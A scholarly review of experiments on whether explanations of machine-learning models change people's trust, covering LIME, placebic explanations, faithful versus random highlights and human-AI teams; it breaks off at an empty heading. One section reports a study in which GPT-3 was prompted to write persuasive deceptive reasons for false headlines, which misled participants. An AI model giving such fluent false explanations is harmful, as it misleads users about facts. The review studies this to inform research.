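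Cramer and colleagues' experiment is the most direct test of the claim among these early studies, and its result went against the claim. But it had only about 20 people in each group. An experiment that small has a good chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is nearly a full standard deviation, so Cramer and colleagues could have missed a modest rise in trust from explanations. They did detect a rise in acceptance. Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment later produced a similar pattern.

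Later papers sometimes distinguish accepting a system from trusting it. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) cites Cramer and colleagues for the claim that explanations promote acceptance of a system, and a different work for the claim that they increase trust.

### Whether the survey supports the claim

Some of the confusion may come from mistaking the purpose of an explanation for its result. *A systematic review and taxonomy of explanations in decision support* (2020) classified studies by what their explanations were for. Some researchers wanted to make the system transparent and expected trust to follow, while others named building trust as the goal. Either kind of study can easily end up cited for the claim that explanations build trust, even if the researchers never tested it.

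Biran and Cotton's survey is a good source for the difference between explaining a model and justifying its predictions, but a weak one for the claim that explanations have a positive effect on trust. It reports no new measurements, and the older studies it cites show only that some explanations made people more willing to accept recommendations. Some of those explanations also led people to overrate what the system recommended. Biran and McKeown's experiment gives better support for explaining predictions, because participants had to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

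## Ribeiro and colleagues' 2016 experiments with LIME

In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin report several experiments, three of them on people. Papenmeier and colleagues cite them for the claim that inappropriate trust does harm, but Ribeiro and colleagues argue for this claim more than they test it. They write that people won't use a model they don't trust, and that acting on an automated diagnosis on blind faith could be catastrophic. Their experiments mostly test whether explanations help people tell which models deserve trust.

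Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish between trusting a single prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in use. Their method, LIME ("local interpretable model-agnostic explanations"), explains single predictions. To help people judge a whole model, they add a procedure that picks a varied set of predictions to explain.

### How LIME explains a prediction

LIME only needs to give the model inputs and record its outputs, so it works with any classifier. It has four steps:

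1. Make many altered copies of the input. For a text, LIME deletes words at random. For a photograph, it divides the picture into patches of similar pixels and greys some of them out.
2. Run the model on each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
4. Fit a simple model that imitates the complex model's outputs on these copies, with heavier copies counting for more.

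The simple model is the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues define it as:

*ξ(x)* = argmin over *g* in *G* of [ *L(f, g, πₓ)* + *Ω(g)* ]

*x* is the input, *f* is the complex model, and *f(x)* is the probability that the model gives to a label such as "atheism". *G* is the set of simple models LIME can choose from, and *g* is any one of them. *πₓ* measures closeness to *x*. *L* grows as *g* gets worse at imitating *f* near *x*, and *Ω* grows as *g* gets more complicated. "Argmin" means that LIME picks the *g* with the smallest total of *L* and *Ω*, so the explanation *ξ(x)* balances fidelity and simplicity.

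In the experiments, *g* is a linear model with a weight for each word that is present. Its loss is:

*L* = the sum, over all copies *z*, of *πₓ(z)* × (*f(z)* − *g(z′)*)²

*πₓ(z)* = exp(−*D(x, z)*² ÷ *σ*²)

The list *z′* records which words the copy keeps, *D* is the distance between the copy and the original, and *σ* sets how quickly a copy's weight falls with distance. *Ω* is zero if *g* uses at most *K* words and infinite if it uses more, which limits the explanation to *K* words.

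Suppose a model gives the three-word post "Posting prayer tonight" a 60% chance of being about atheism. The table shows its outputs for the post and four shorter copies. The weights use *σ* = 0.25 and cosine distance, a common way to compare texts.

| Words kept | Model's probability of "atheism" | Weight of the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Posting, prayer, tonight | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Posting, prayer | 0.60 | 0.58 |
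| Posting, tonight | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| prayer, tonight | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| tonight | 0.30 | 0.06 |

A linear model that starts at 0.30, adds 0.50 for "Posting" and subtracts 0.20 for "prayer" matches every row. The explanation shows that the classifier leans towards atheism because of "Posting", a word that has nothing to do with atheism. A linear model rarely fits a real classifier this closely. When it doesn't, the weights on the copies affect which linear model fits best. An error on a two-word copy counts about ten times as much as the same error on a one-word copy.

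Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it correctly labelled 94% of posts it had not seen. LIME showed that it was using words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) explains how to read LIME's output for a similar classifier. If "Posting" has a weight of 0.15, deleting it should cut the probability of atheism from 0.58 to 0.43. That estimate comes from LIME's simple approximation of the classifier, whose actual output might change by a different amount.

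Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the method has limits. If the complex model's output varies erratically even close to the input, no linear model will approximate it well. Greying out patches also can't reveal that a model labels photographs "retro" because they are sepia-toned, since the tone is in every patch. Ribeiro and colleagues thought LIME was fairly robust to the randomness of its copies, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) found that this sampling makes the explanations uncertain. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) surveys the method's many known problems and proposed fixes.

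People can learn little about a whole model from one explanation, and few will read hundreds. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore score each word by how much it matters across many explanations. Their procedure, which they call "submodular pick", then selects inputs one at a time, always taking the one whose explanation adds uncovered words with the highest total score.

### Tests on simulated users

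Before testing LIME with people, Ribeiro and colleagues ran computer simulations in which classifiers labeled reviews of books and DVDs positive or negative. They first checked fidelity by training simple classifiers that used at most ten words for any review. They therefore knew which words mattered, and LIME found more than 90% of them on average.

They then wrote programs to simulate users. In one test, they labeled a random quarter of the words untrustworthy and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing those words changed the classifier's answer. The simulated user had access only to the explanation. It discounted the untrustworthy words there and distrusted the prediction if this changed the simple model's answer. Its judgments were more accurate with LIME than with three other methods of choosing words, for every classifier tested.

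In another test, the simulated user had to choose the better of two classifiers. Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial words to the reviews. Each word was twice as common in one class as in the other in the training data, but equally common in both classes in the final test data. They looked for pairs of classifiers that scored almost the same on data like the training set but differed by at least 5% on the final test. The simulated user chose the classifier that depended less on the artificial words it had seen in the explanations. Over 800 runs, it chose the better classifier more often with LIME than with a "greedy" method, which deletes the most influential words one by one until the prediction changes.

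These programs never miss a bad word in an explanation, get bored or make arithmetic mistakes. Their success means that LIME's explanations contain the information needed to judge a classifier, but a person might still overlook it.

### Online workers choose and repair a classifier

For the first two experiments on people, Ribeiro and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The workers knew the basics of religion but were not experts in machine learning. They compared two versions of the newsgroup classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues trained one on the original posts and the other on posts without many of the words that would be useless elsewhere, such as those in headers. To test both versions outside the newsgroups, they collected 819 web pages about each subject.

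| Version | Accuracy on newsgroup posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The original version did little better than guessing, which would get 50% of the web pages right. Someone who trusted the newsgroup scores would choose it and get about 190 more of the 1,638 pages wrong. This is the closest the paper comes to showing that misplaced trust does harm, although the trust is in a test score and nobody actually made that choice.

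Each worker saw explanations of up to six words from both versions for six posts, then chose the version they expected to do better in the real world. Ribeiro and colleagues tested four settings with 100 people in each, combining either LIME or the greedy method with either submodular pick or a random choice of posts. Workers were good at finding the better version in all four settings, and did best with LIME and submodular pick.

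But every worker saw some kind of explanation. The paper compares their choices with a rule that always picks the version with the higher newsgroup score, not with the choices of people who saw only the posts and predictions. The explanations may also have made the task easy. A worker who preferred the version with more religious words would have been right, but this approach would fail for a classifier that used sensible words badly.

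In the second experiment, workers repaired the worse version. They saw explanations for ten posts, with ten words each, and marked the words that the classifier should stop using. Ten workers produced ten new classifiers. Five workers then separately cleaned each of those, which gave 50, and a third round gave 250. A round took 3.6 minutes on average, so each final classifier had received about 11 minutes of cleaning. Accuracy rose on the web pages, which the workers did not know existed, and it rose more when submodular pick chose the posts than when they were chosen at random.

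Workers didn't need to trust the classifier for the explanations to improve it. They used the explanations to find and delete irrelevant words, such as "Host", which has nothing to do with religion. Again, there was no comparison group that worked without explanations, for example by deleting words from a list of the most common ones.

A later experiment on text, reported in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), did include a comparison group that saw no explanations. People edited hotel reviews to make a classifier less confident in its label. With a linear classifier, people who had seen its word weights did better than the comparison group. With BERT, a more complex neural network, popular methods of explaining single predictions gave people no advantage, but seeing the word weights of a linear model trained to imitate BERT did help. Without a comparison group, we therefore can't simply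 credit the explanations for the success of Ribeiro and colleagues' workers.

### Huskies and wolves

The third experiment is the best known and, according to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, the only one of the three that measured trust. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to detect snow, so on 60 other photographs it answered "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

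The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers. Eight answers were right, but the classifier had called a husky in snow a wolf, and a wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which showed the patches that had counted towards the answer and greyed out the rest. For the husky in snow, the visible patches were background. The students answered the questions again after seeing the explanations.

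Ten of the 27 students trusted the classifier before seeing the explanations, and 3 did afterwards. Three independent readers checked the students' written answers. By majority vote, they found that 12 students had mentioned snow or the background before the explanations and 25 had afterwards.

In the paper's only direct measurement of people's trust, explanations lowered it, which was appropriate because the classifier was bad. The result supports the claim that explanations can make trust more accurate and contradicts the claim that they always raise it.

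Even so, researchers sometimes cite the paper for the opposite effect. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* cites it for the claim that explanations can help increase users' trust in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues do say something similar about a different picture, in which a neural network mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one. LIME showed that the network had relied on the fretboard, and they write that such an explanation "enhances trust in the classifier" because the mistake was reasonable. They didn't test this on anyone. They also cite Herlocker and colleagues' film study and Dzindolet and colleagues' experiments with camouflaged soldiers as evidence that explanations can increase acceptance.

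### Weaknesses of the husky experiment

Ribeiro and colleagues note that their sample was small. They also report only totals, so the paper doesn't show how many students changed their minds in each direction. If seven students stopped trusting the classifier and none started, a sign test gives p = 0.02. If the three who trusted it at the end had all distrusted it at first, ten had stopped trusting it, and p rises to 0.09. The evidence that more students noticed the background is much stronger, with p below 0.01 however individual answers changed.

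The experiment had no control group. Every student looked at the same ten photographs twice, and a second look might have been enough for some of them to notice the snow. Asking the same question again can also hint that the first answer was wrong. Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt (2021), in *Two4Two*, cite Ribeiro and colleagues' paper as an example of research that shows a method can work but doesn't compare it to a baseline. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, point out that the experiment also lacked a group that saw uninformative explanations, which would have shown whether any extra picture makes people pay more attention.

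The flaw was unusually easy to see because snow fills whole patches of a photograph, and LIME explains images by highlighting patches. The students had also learned about misleading patterns in training data, unlike most people who use AI. Other research has found that even professionals misread explanation tools. The students judged the classifier as a whole, so the experiment does not show whether explanations help someone decide a single case, which Bansal and colleagues later tested.

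The most serious gap is that the students never judged a good classifier. If explanations make people suspicious of every model, trust in a good husky classifier might also have fallen, say from 20 students to 8. The figures for the bad classifier would be the same, but the explanations that reduced misplaced trust in it would also have made students wrongly distrust a good one.

After the explanations, three students still trusted the classifier, but only two failed to mention the background, so at least one had noticed the flaw and trusted the classifier anyway. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, saw the same thing in pilot studies, where people called a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased.

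### Later experiments with the missing comparisons

Colin and colleagues repeated the husky task with 242 people and a similar biased classifier, but did not test LIME or ask about trust. Participants studied the classifier's answers to a few photographs. Some saw the photographs alone, some saw highlighting that showed what had influenced the classifier, and some saw irrelevant highlighting. They then predicted the classifier's answers to new photographs, without explanations. After three rounds of practice, people who had seen no highlighting predicted 62.9% of the answers correctly, those who had seen irrelevant highlighting predicted 61.4%, and those who had seen highlighting from the best of six explanation methods predicted 84.1%.

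This makes it much more likely that the explanations, and not just a second look, helped Ribeiro and colleagues' students find the snow. But none of the six methods helped when Colin and colleagues switched to photographs of two similar species of fox. They suggest that highlighting shows people which part of an image a model uses but not what it detects there. Knowing the location is enough for people to recognize that the model is using snow, but not to work out which detail of an animal's ears it is using.

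Sixt and colleagues made the flaws harder to spot. They used computer-generated animals built from blocks, and asked 240 people which features mattered to a classifier. One group saw no explanations, only a grid of pictures sorted by the classifier's output, and was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw how each picture would have to change to get a different answer scored 84.5%, a difference that chance could easily produce. A third group saw highlighted examples of patterns that the classifier had picked up, and scored 32.2%, well below the 50% they would have got by guessing. A good display of a model's answers can therefore provide much of the benefit that people credit to explanations, and the ten photographs of dogs and wolves in Ribeiro's experiment were not a very good display.

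Other experiments also included a sound model. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to imagine they were testing dog-breed classifiers for a company, and to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each one for sale. Everyone saw explanations produced by one of three highlighting methods. Across the three methods, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound classifier, and 2, 2 and 3 for one that had learned to rely on backgrounds. Most people said the highlighting for the flawed classifier was not where they expected it, but some recommended the classifier anyway.

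The same team, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), tested 200 people in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* and added a group without explanations. They warned half of the participants that a model might be using irrelevant signals. Participants who were not warned gave the flawed model a median rating of 4 without explanations and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation. Explanations therefore moved opinion in the same direction as in the husky experiment, but only to the middle of the scale. One of the three kinds also lowered the rating of the sound model from 4 to 3, a general suspicion that Ribeiro and colleagues had no way to detect. The flawed model's rating fell to 2 only among people who were warned and saw explanations based on named concepts. The students in the husky experiment were not warned, but they could recognise the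 flaw at a glance.

The largest of these comparisons, Kaufman and colleagues' *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), included LIME and measured trust directly. In a series of studies, 818 people without expertise in machine learning saw explanations of models that approved or refused loans. People who understood a biased model better trusted it less, largely because they were more likely to notice the bias. When the researchers made the model itself fairer, trust rose by 0.44 standard deviations. Since trust followed the quality of the model, this is good evidence that explanations can do more than make people suspicious.

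Kaufman and colleagues also raised trust without making the model fairer. Changing the design of the explanation so that the bias was less noticeable raised trust by 0.19 standard deviations, although people understood the model almost as well. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, got a similar result with a model that predicted that every Black man would fail the bar exam and everyone else would pass. They added accurate but irrelevant details to the model's explanations, and people who saw the most details trusted it more than people who saw the fewest. LIME lowered the students' trust in the husky classifier because it showed them the snow, and an equally accurate explanation that left out the snow might have raised it.

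## Experiments with false and empty explanations

Correll, Havens and Nourani raised trust in a bad model by adding details that were accurate but irrelevant. Other researchers have given people explanations that contain no information, misdescribe the model or support a false claim. If these raise trust as much as accurate, informative ones do, a rise in trust is not evidence that people learned anything.

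### Asking to use the photocopier

The idea that an empty reason can persuade people comes from a psychology experiment in a library. *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) describes how an experimenter approached 120 people at a photocopier and asked to go first. The experimenter gave some people a real reason (being in a rush), some no reason, and others an empty one, "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone who wants to use a photocopier.

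When the experimenter had 5 pages to copy, 60% of people agreed when given no reason, 94% after the real reason and 93% after the empty one. With 20 pages, the real reason worked better than the empty one. Langer and colleagues called the pattern with 5 pages mindlessness. People follow a script such as "comply if there is a reason", and they examine the reason only when complying takes more effort.

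A blog post, *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), counted 1,514 citations of the result, including many recent ones that took it at face value. But the result did not hold up well when *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1985) tested it again at photocopiers. People agreed less often when the experimenter gave not wanting to wait as the reason than when the experimenter gave feeling sick, so they were paying some attention to the reason. Two further photocopier studies also failed to reproduce the original pattern.

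### A diet app with nothing to say

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested empty explanations in software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. They gave 30 people with IT backgrounds a mock-up of a nutrition app and asked them to plan meals for their mother, who wanted to lose a few kilos and whose least favourite food was salad. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives.

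Ten people saw no explanations. Ten saw real ones, which described how the app calculated calories and nutrients from the mother's details. The other ten saw "placebic" explanations, named after the placebo, such as a statement that the app needed the details because the algorithm required them.

Two of the ten people who saw no explanations agreed with the statement "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations", compared with nine of the ten who saw empty explanations and all ten who saw real ones. Even in groups this small, chance would rarely produce a gap between two and nine (p ≈ 0.005, Fisher's exact test), although this was the most striking result among several trust questions. Eight people who saw empty explanations felt they had understood how the app processed the data, compared with six who saw real ones.

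Nobody without explanations chose the salad, while four people in each of the other groups did. But the "empty" text at that point also contained a real promise, that the recommended meal would give the best result, even though the reason given, that the algorithm had calculated it, was empty. The four people who chose the salad after reading this text said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have been responding to the promise and not to the form of an explanation. The recommendation was also easy to accept because nobody had to eat the salad.

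Later results with empty explanations are mixed. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) summarises several. In an experiment by Bingjie Liu, empty explanations raised trust when people thought the explanations came from a human, but not when people thought they came from a machine. Pias and colleagues found that people agreed with an AI classifier much more often when given an empty explanation than when given none.

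### Faithful and random highlights

Papenmeier and colleagues tested explanations that misdescribed the model. Participants played a company's social media administrator who had to find offensive tweets. Each person labelled 15 tweets alone, then labelled the same 15, described as "very similar" tweets, with a classifier's help. Any changed answer could therefore be a sign of the classifier's influence. Of the 327 people who took part, 286 completed the survey and passed the attention check.

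The researchers used three classifiers. The best, a neural network, classified 97% of tweets correctly. The middle one, a simpler model that they had deliberately made cruder, classified 76% correctly. The worst was the same neural network trained with the labels swapped, so it classified only 3% correctly.

Each person saw one classifier, either without highlighting or with four words highlighted in each tweet. Faithful highlights marked the words that had most influenced the classifier, and random highlights marked four words chosen at random. When given only the highlighted words, the classifiers gave the original label at least 97% of the time with faithful highlights and about 75% of the time with random ones. Guessing would give 50%, so the random highlights were poor explanations but still carried some information, presumably because four words out of about 15 often include a telling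 one.

The table gives average trust scores from the questionnaire, where higher scores mean more trust. The last column shows how often people switched to the classifier's label when it was wrong, as a share of the times they could have.

| Classifier's accuracy | Highlights | Reported trust | Switched to a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | None | 3.0 | 6% |
| 97% | Faithful | 2.7 | 36% |
| 97% | Random | 2.7 | 17% |
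| 76% | None | 2.6 | 11% |
| 76% | Faithful | 2.6 | 12% |
| 76% | Random | 2.2 | 13% |
| 3% | None | 2.0 | 9% |
| 3% | Faithful | 1.9 | 7% |
| 3% | Random | 2.0 | 7% |

With the best classifier, both kinds of highlighting lowered reported trust. With the middle one, only random highlighting did. With the worst, highlighting made no measurable difference.

Papenmeier and colleagues conclude that accuracy mattered most. Without highlights, trust fell by a full point between the best and the worst classifier, while highlighting never changed it by more than 0.4. But most of that drop came from the worst classifier, which was wrong about almost everything and which no company would use. Between the two more realistic classifiers, a 21-percentage-point drop in accuracy lowered trust without highlights by 0.4. Random highlights lowered trust in the middle classifier by the same amount.

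Accuracy also mattered in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022), which found that a model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed generally affected trust more than the confidence the model attached to its predictions. But people are not very good at using accuracy. Participants rated the worst tweet classifier much less predictable than the best one. The two were equally predictable, because anyone who reversed every label from the worst one would have been right 97% of the time.

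It is less clear why faithful highlights lowered trust in a classifier that was nearly always right. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people expect a program to reason as they do. The network picks words by statistical association, so its choices may look odd to someone who reads the tweet for its meaning. The experiment did not test this idea. If it is right, people learned something true about the classifier from the highlights, but their trust became less accurate because they trusted it less when it deserved more trust than the other systems.

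The experiment also gives only limited support to Papenmeier and colleagues' claim that faithful explanations can't trick people into trusting a bad classifier. Their bad classifier called almost every offensive tweet harmless, and the annotators had all agreed on how to label each tweet, so participants could see the mistakes for themselves, with or without highlights.

### What people reported and what they did

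The questionnaire and the behaviour in the last column support opposite conclusions about whether highlighting made people more sceptical. People who saw the best classifier without highlights reported the most trust, but they switched to its wrong label only 6% of the time. With faithful highlights, people reported less trust but switched 36% of the time.

The switching score is noisy for the best classifier because that classifier made so few mistakes. With around 32 people in each group, the difference between 6% and 36% is perhaps nine or ten people changing one answer. Papenmeier and colleagues call the results of this measure ambiguous.

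They use Langer's idea to explain the mismatch. People may think carefully when a questionnaire asks about trust but relabel tweets without much thought. Alternatively, a highlight may change how someone reads the tweet. A harmless tweet looks worse when a crude word in it is in colour, so a reader could change their answer without trusting the software more.

*It's Complicated* (2022), by Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues, repeated the team's 2019 test with 959 participants. The effect of explanations again depended on the classifier's accuracy, and reported trust again differed from behaviour. This makes it less likely that the mismatch in 2019 was an accident of the small groups.

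*Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020) reports an experiment with software that recognises activities in videos, and its results are consistent with the result for the middle classifier. People performed worse and agreed with the system less often when its explanations were inaccurate than when they were accurate or absent. Inaccurate explanations can therefore do more harm than no explanations when people can tell that they are inaccurate.

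### Data scientists and doctored charts

Harmanpreet Kaur, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether professionals notice bad explanations more easily, in a study described in MIT Technology Review's *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020). Eleven AI professionals at Microsoft examined a model trained on income data from the 1994 US census, using two popular tools that chart what a model has learned from its data.

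The charts helped some participants find missing values, but people also misread the charts, and some couldn't describe what they showed. The tools made participants more confident about putting the model to use, even when they felt that something was wrong, and even when the researchers had manipulated the charts so that they made no sense. A survey of around 200 machine-learning professionals found similar confusion. Many were willing to decide whether to deploy a model using charts whose mathematics they admitted they didn't understand.

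Kaur told MIT Technology Review that people had justified oddities in the data "by creating narratives that explained them". Unlike the people who responded mindlessly at the photocopier, the professionals were thinking about the charts, but they used their expertise to make sense of them when they should have doubted them. All eleven worked with the tools, so the sessions can't show how willing they would have been to deploy the model without the charts.

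### Persuasive reasons for false headlines

Language models can write a specific, fluent reason for almost any claim. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, tested how such reasons affect people's beliefs. They had GPT-3, a much weaker model than today's, complete the sentences "This is true because…" and "This is false because…" for news headlines and trivia. This gave them an honest and a deceptive reason for every statement.

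The 1,192 participants each rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw the AI's verdict, which was wrong about half the time, and could revise their answer. Half saw only the verdict, and the others also saw the AI's reason for it. For example, one false headline said that Planned Parenthood had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". The AI's deceptive reason described a nationwide bus tour with stops in several cities, including Raleigh.

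Wrong verdicts misled people even without reasons, and adding deceptive reasons made this worse. For headlines, the researchers estimated that a deceptive reason raised belief in false ones by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72 points. Since the comparison group saw equally wrong verdicts without reasons, this is strong evidence that an explanation doesn't have to be true to affect what people believe.

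The better-known finding, that deceptive reasons persuaded people more than honest ones, is weaker. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), the published account of the headline experiment, reports that the researchers had not preregistered this comparison. They measured persuasion by how far a rating moved, so if people start out roughly right, deceptive reasons can change their ratings more than honest ones can. For example, someone who already gives a true headline a 4 can move up by only 1 point after an honest reason but down by 3 after a deceptive one.

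At least one trivia example is also wrong. Danry and colleagues list "The black box in a plane is black" as a true statement and count the explanation that it is bright orange, to help searchers find it, as deceptive. Flight recorders are bright orange. The estimates above come from headlines, so this mistake does not affect them.

Danry and colleagues found that people who reported more trust in the AI were more easily misled when it gave a verdict without a reason. Adding a reason increased the AI's influence, but the researchers found no sign that the increase depended on trust. People who called themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were more likely to believe a false headline after reading a deceptive reason. The researchers suspect overconfidence, but participants rated their knowledge after reading the AI's reason, which may itself have made them feel knowledgeable.

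Some of the deceptive reasons would have supported the verdict if they had been true, while others had bad logic and would not have supported it even then. People believed false headlines about 0.35 points less when the logic was bad. For true headlines, the effect of bad logic was too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

### Satisfied users who learned nothing

Researchers can also identify an empty explanation by testing whether it helps people after it is removed. In a 2025 study, Shymanski, Brue and Sen had online workers solve chess puzzles with an AI assistant. Some received "actionable" explanations, which contained information they could use in later puzzles, and others received empty ones. Those with actionable explanations did significantly better on the tests.

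The team then studied a task that few people know well, choosing when to claim a US Social Security pension. Claiming later brings larger monthly payments but fewer of them. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, 189 people practised on ten imaginary cases. After each answer they saw the best age to claim, and two of the three groups also saw an explanation. One group read empty explanations, for example that claiming at 70 would produce the most benefits in the long run. The other read actionable ones, for example that the person would live a long time and should therefore claim later to increase the monthly payments.

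Everyone then worked on ten new cases without help. People who had read actionable explanations were off by an average of 2.5 years, compared with 2.9 years for those who had read no explanations and 3.1 for those who had read empty ones. The empty explanations did not improve people's accuracy, but people were as satisfied with the agent that gave them as with the one that gave actionable explanations.

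Shymanski and colleagues did not measure trust. All three groups rated the practice session, and their ratings did not differ significantly. People who made fewer errors gave higher ratings, which suggests that they were partly rating their own success. The study shows that users can fail to tell an empty explanation from a useful one, but it does not support the stronger claim that people like any explanation better than none.

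### When people notice

Empty reasons and random highlights are both worthless as explanations, but a random highlight is easier to recognize as wrong. The diet app's empty sentences were true, since the app did need the mother's weight, so a reader who skims them finds nothing to object to. A random highlight marks a particular word as the reason a tweet is offensive, and anyone who can read the tweet can see when that is implausible. This may be why trust rose in the diet app experiment and fell in the tweet experiment, although the tasks and the people also differed.

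People also need a reason to examine an explanation closely. In the photocopier study, an empty reason worked only when the favour was small. Participants trusted Papenmeier and colleagues' middle classifier less with random highlights than with faithful ones. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that its three or four mistakes in each set of 15 may have made people wary. With the best classifier, which gave little cause for suspicion, participants reported the same trust with either kind of highlight. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), an online study of decision-support software, many participants spent little time on the explanations and did not always consider them in detail.

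People who study an explanation carefully can still miss its errors if they have nothing to compare it with. The data scientists studied their charts and still explained away the nonsense, perhaps because they had no independent idea of what a correct chart would look like. Readers of the false headline could not check whether there was a bus tour, but they could notice when a reason didn't support its conclusion, because they needed only the text in front of them.

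These results don't show that people respond to fidelity itself, which they can't see. In the tweet experiment, the random highlights were unfaithful to the classifier and also looked wrong, so we can't tell which of the two people responded to. Papenmeier and colleagues call for tests of explanations that look sensible but misdescribe the model. Danry's experiment comes close to this test. The researchers told GPT-3 which verdict to defend, so neither the honest nor the deceptive reasons described how an AI had reached that verdict, yet people found many of them convincing. Developers therefore can't use people's trust to check whether an explanation, including a chatbot's reasoning trace, is faithful.

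Eiband and colleagues propose that experimenters compare real explanations with empty ones as well as with no explanation. Colin and colleagues made a similar comparison using irrelevant highlighting. Neither Cramer's experiment with the art recommender nor Schemmer's with hotel reviews included empty explanations, so the greater acceptance they found might have come partly from the mere presence of an explanation.

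## Bansal and colleagues' test of human-AI teams

If an AI is much better than people at a task, anything that makes people agree with it more often will improve their results, even if they get no better at judging its answers. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) listed eight studies that had reported better teamwork with explanations, and argued that this was true of them. In the seven with comparable figures, people with an AI's help did better than people alone, but the AI would have done better still on its own.

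The clearest example is Lai and Tan's *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018). Groups of 80 online workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with different kinds of help from a program that was right 87% of the time.

| What people saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| The review only | 51.1% |
| The program's label | 61.9% |
| The label and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
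| The label and highlighted words | 72.5% |
| The label and the program's accuracy | 74.6% |

Highlighting raised the score by more than 10 percentage points over the label alone. Telling people the program's accuracy raised the score slightly more than highlighting did, although an accuracy figure gives no information about any particular review. Even randomly highlighted words made people follow the label more often, and anyone who followed every label would have scored 87%. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy had already noticed in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) that Lai and Tan's explanations made people accept more wrong labels as well as more right ones.

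Bansal and colleagues asked whether explanations lead to complementary performance, in which the team beats both the person and the AI. Explanations can be useful even when they don't achieve this. If the law requires a judge to make the final decision, raising the judge's accuracy from 62% to 73% is worthwhile even if the AI alone would reach 87%.

Bansal and colleagues overstate the results of two earlier studies. They write that explanations improved the team's accuracy in the studies they list, but neither Zhang and colleagues nor Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, found such an improvement.

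### An AI about as good as the people

Bansal and colleagues chose three tasks that online workers could do without training. In two of them, workers decided whether a beer or book review was mainly positive or negative. In the third, they answered multiple-choice logic questions from preparation material for the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was RoBERTa, a 2019 language model far weaker than today's. The researchers measured how well people did alone, then picked questions on which the AI did about equally well.

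| Task | Questions | People alone, in pilot tests | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 50 | 87% | 84% |
| Book reviews | 50 | 85% | 84% |
| LSAT questions | 20 | 67% | 65% |

The main experiment involved 1,626 people, with around 100 in each group. One group for each task worked alone. The others saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, with one of these additions:

- no explanation
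- reasons for the AI's answer
- reasons for the AI's two most likely answers
- "adaptive" explanations, which gave reasons for one answer when the AI was confident and for two when it was not
- for reviews only, adaptive explanations that a researcher had chosen by hand.

For reviews, the reasons were words highlighted using LIME. No automatic method could write sensible reasons for the LSAT answers, so a researcher condensed explanations from a preparation book and wrote arguments for the wrong options in the same style.

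Bansal and colleagues deliberately chose a demanding baseline for explanations, the model's confidence scores. Most models can produce these scores easily, so an explanation ought to add something to them. RoBERTa's raw scores were unreliable, so the researchers adjusted them to match how often the model was right.

People who judged reviews earned 5 cents for each correct answer, plus 50 cents if they got more than 90% right or a dollar if they got more than 95%. Because the AI scored 84%, nobody could win these bonuses by copying it. These participants earned an average of $3.35 for 13 minutes. LSAT participants earned 30 cents for each correct answer, plus bonuses for reaching 30%, 50% and 85%, and averaged $6.30 for 16 minutes. They could have won the 50% bonus by copying the AI, so they had less reason to look for its mistakes.

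### Better teams, but no gain from explanations

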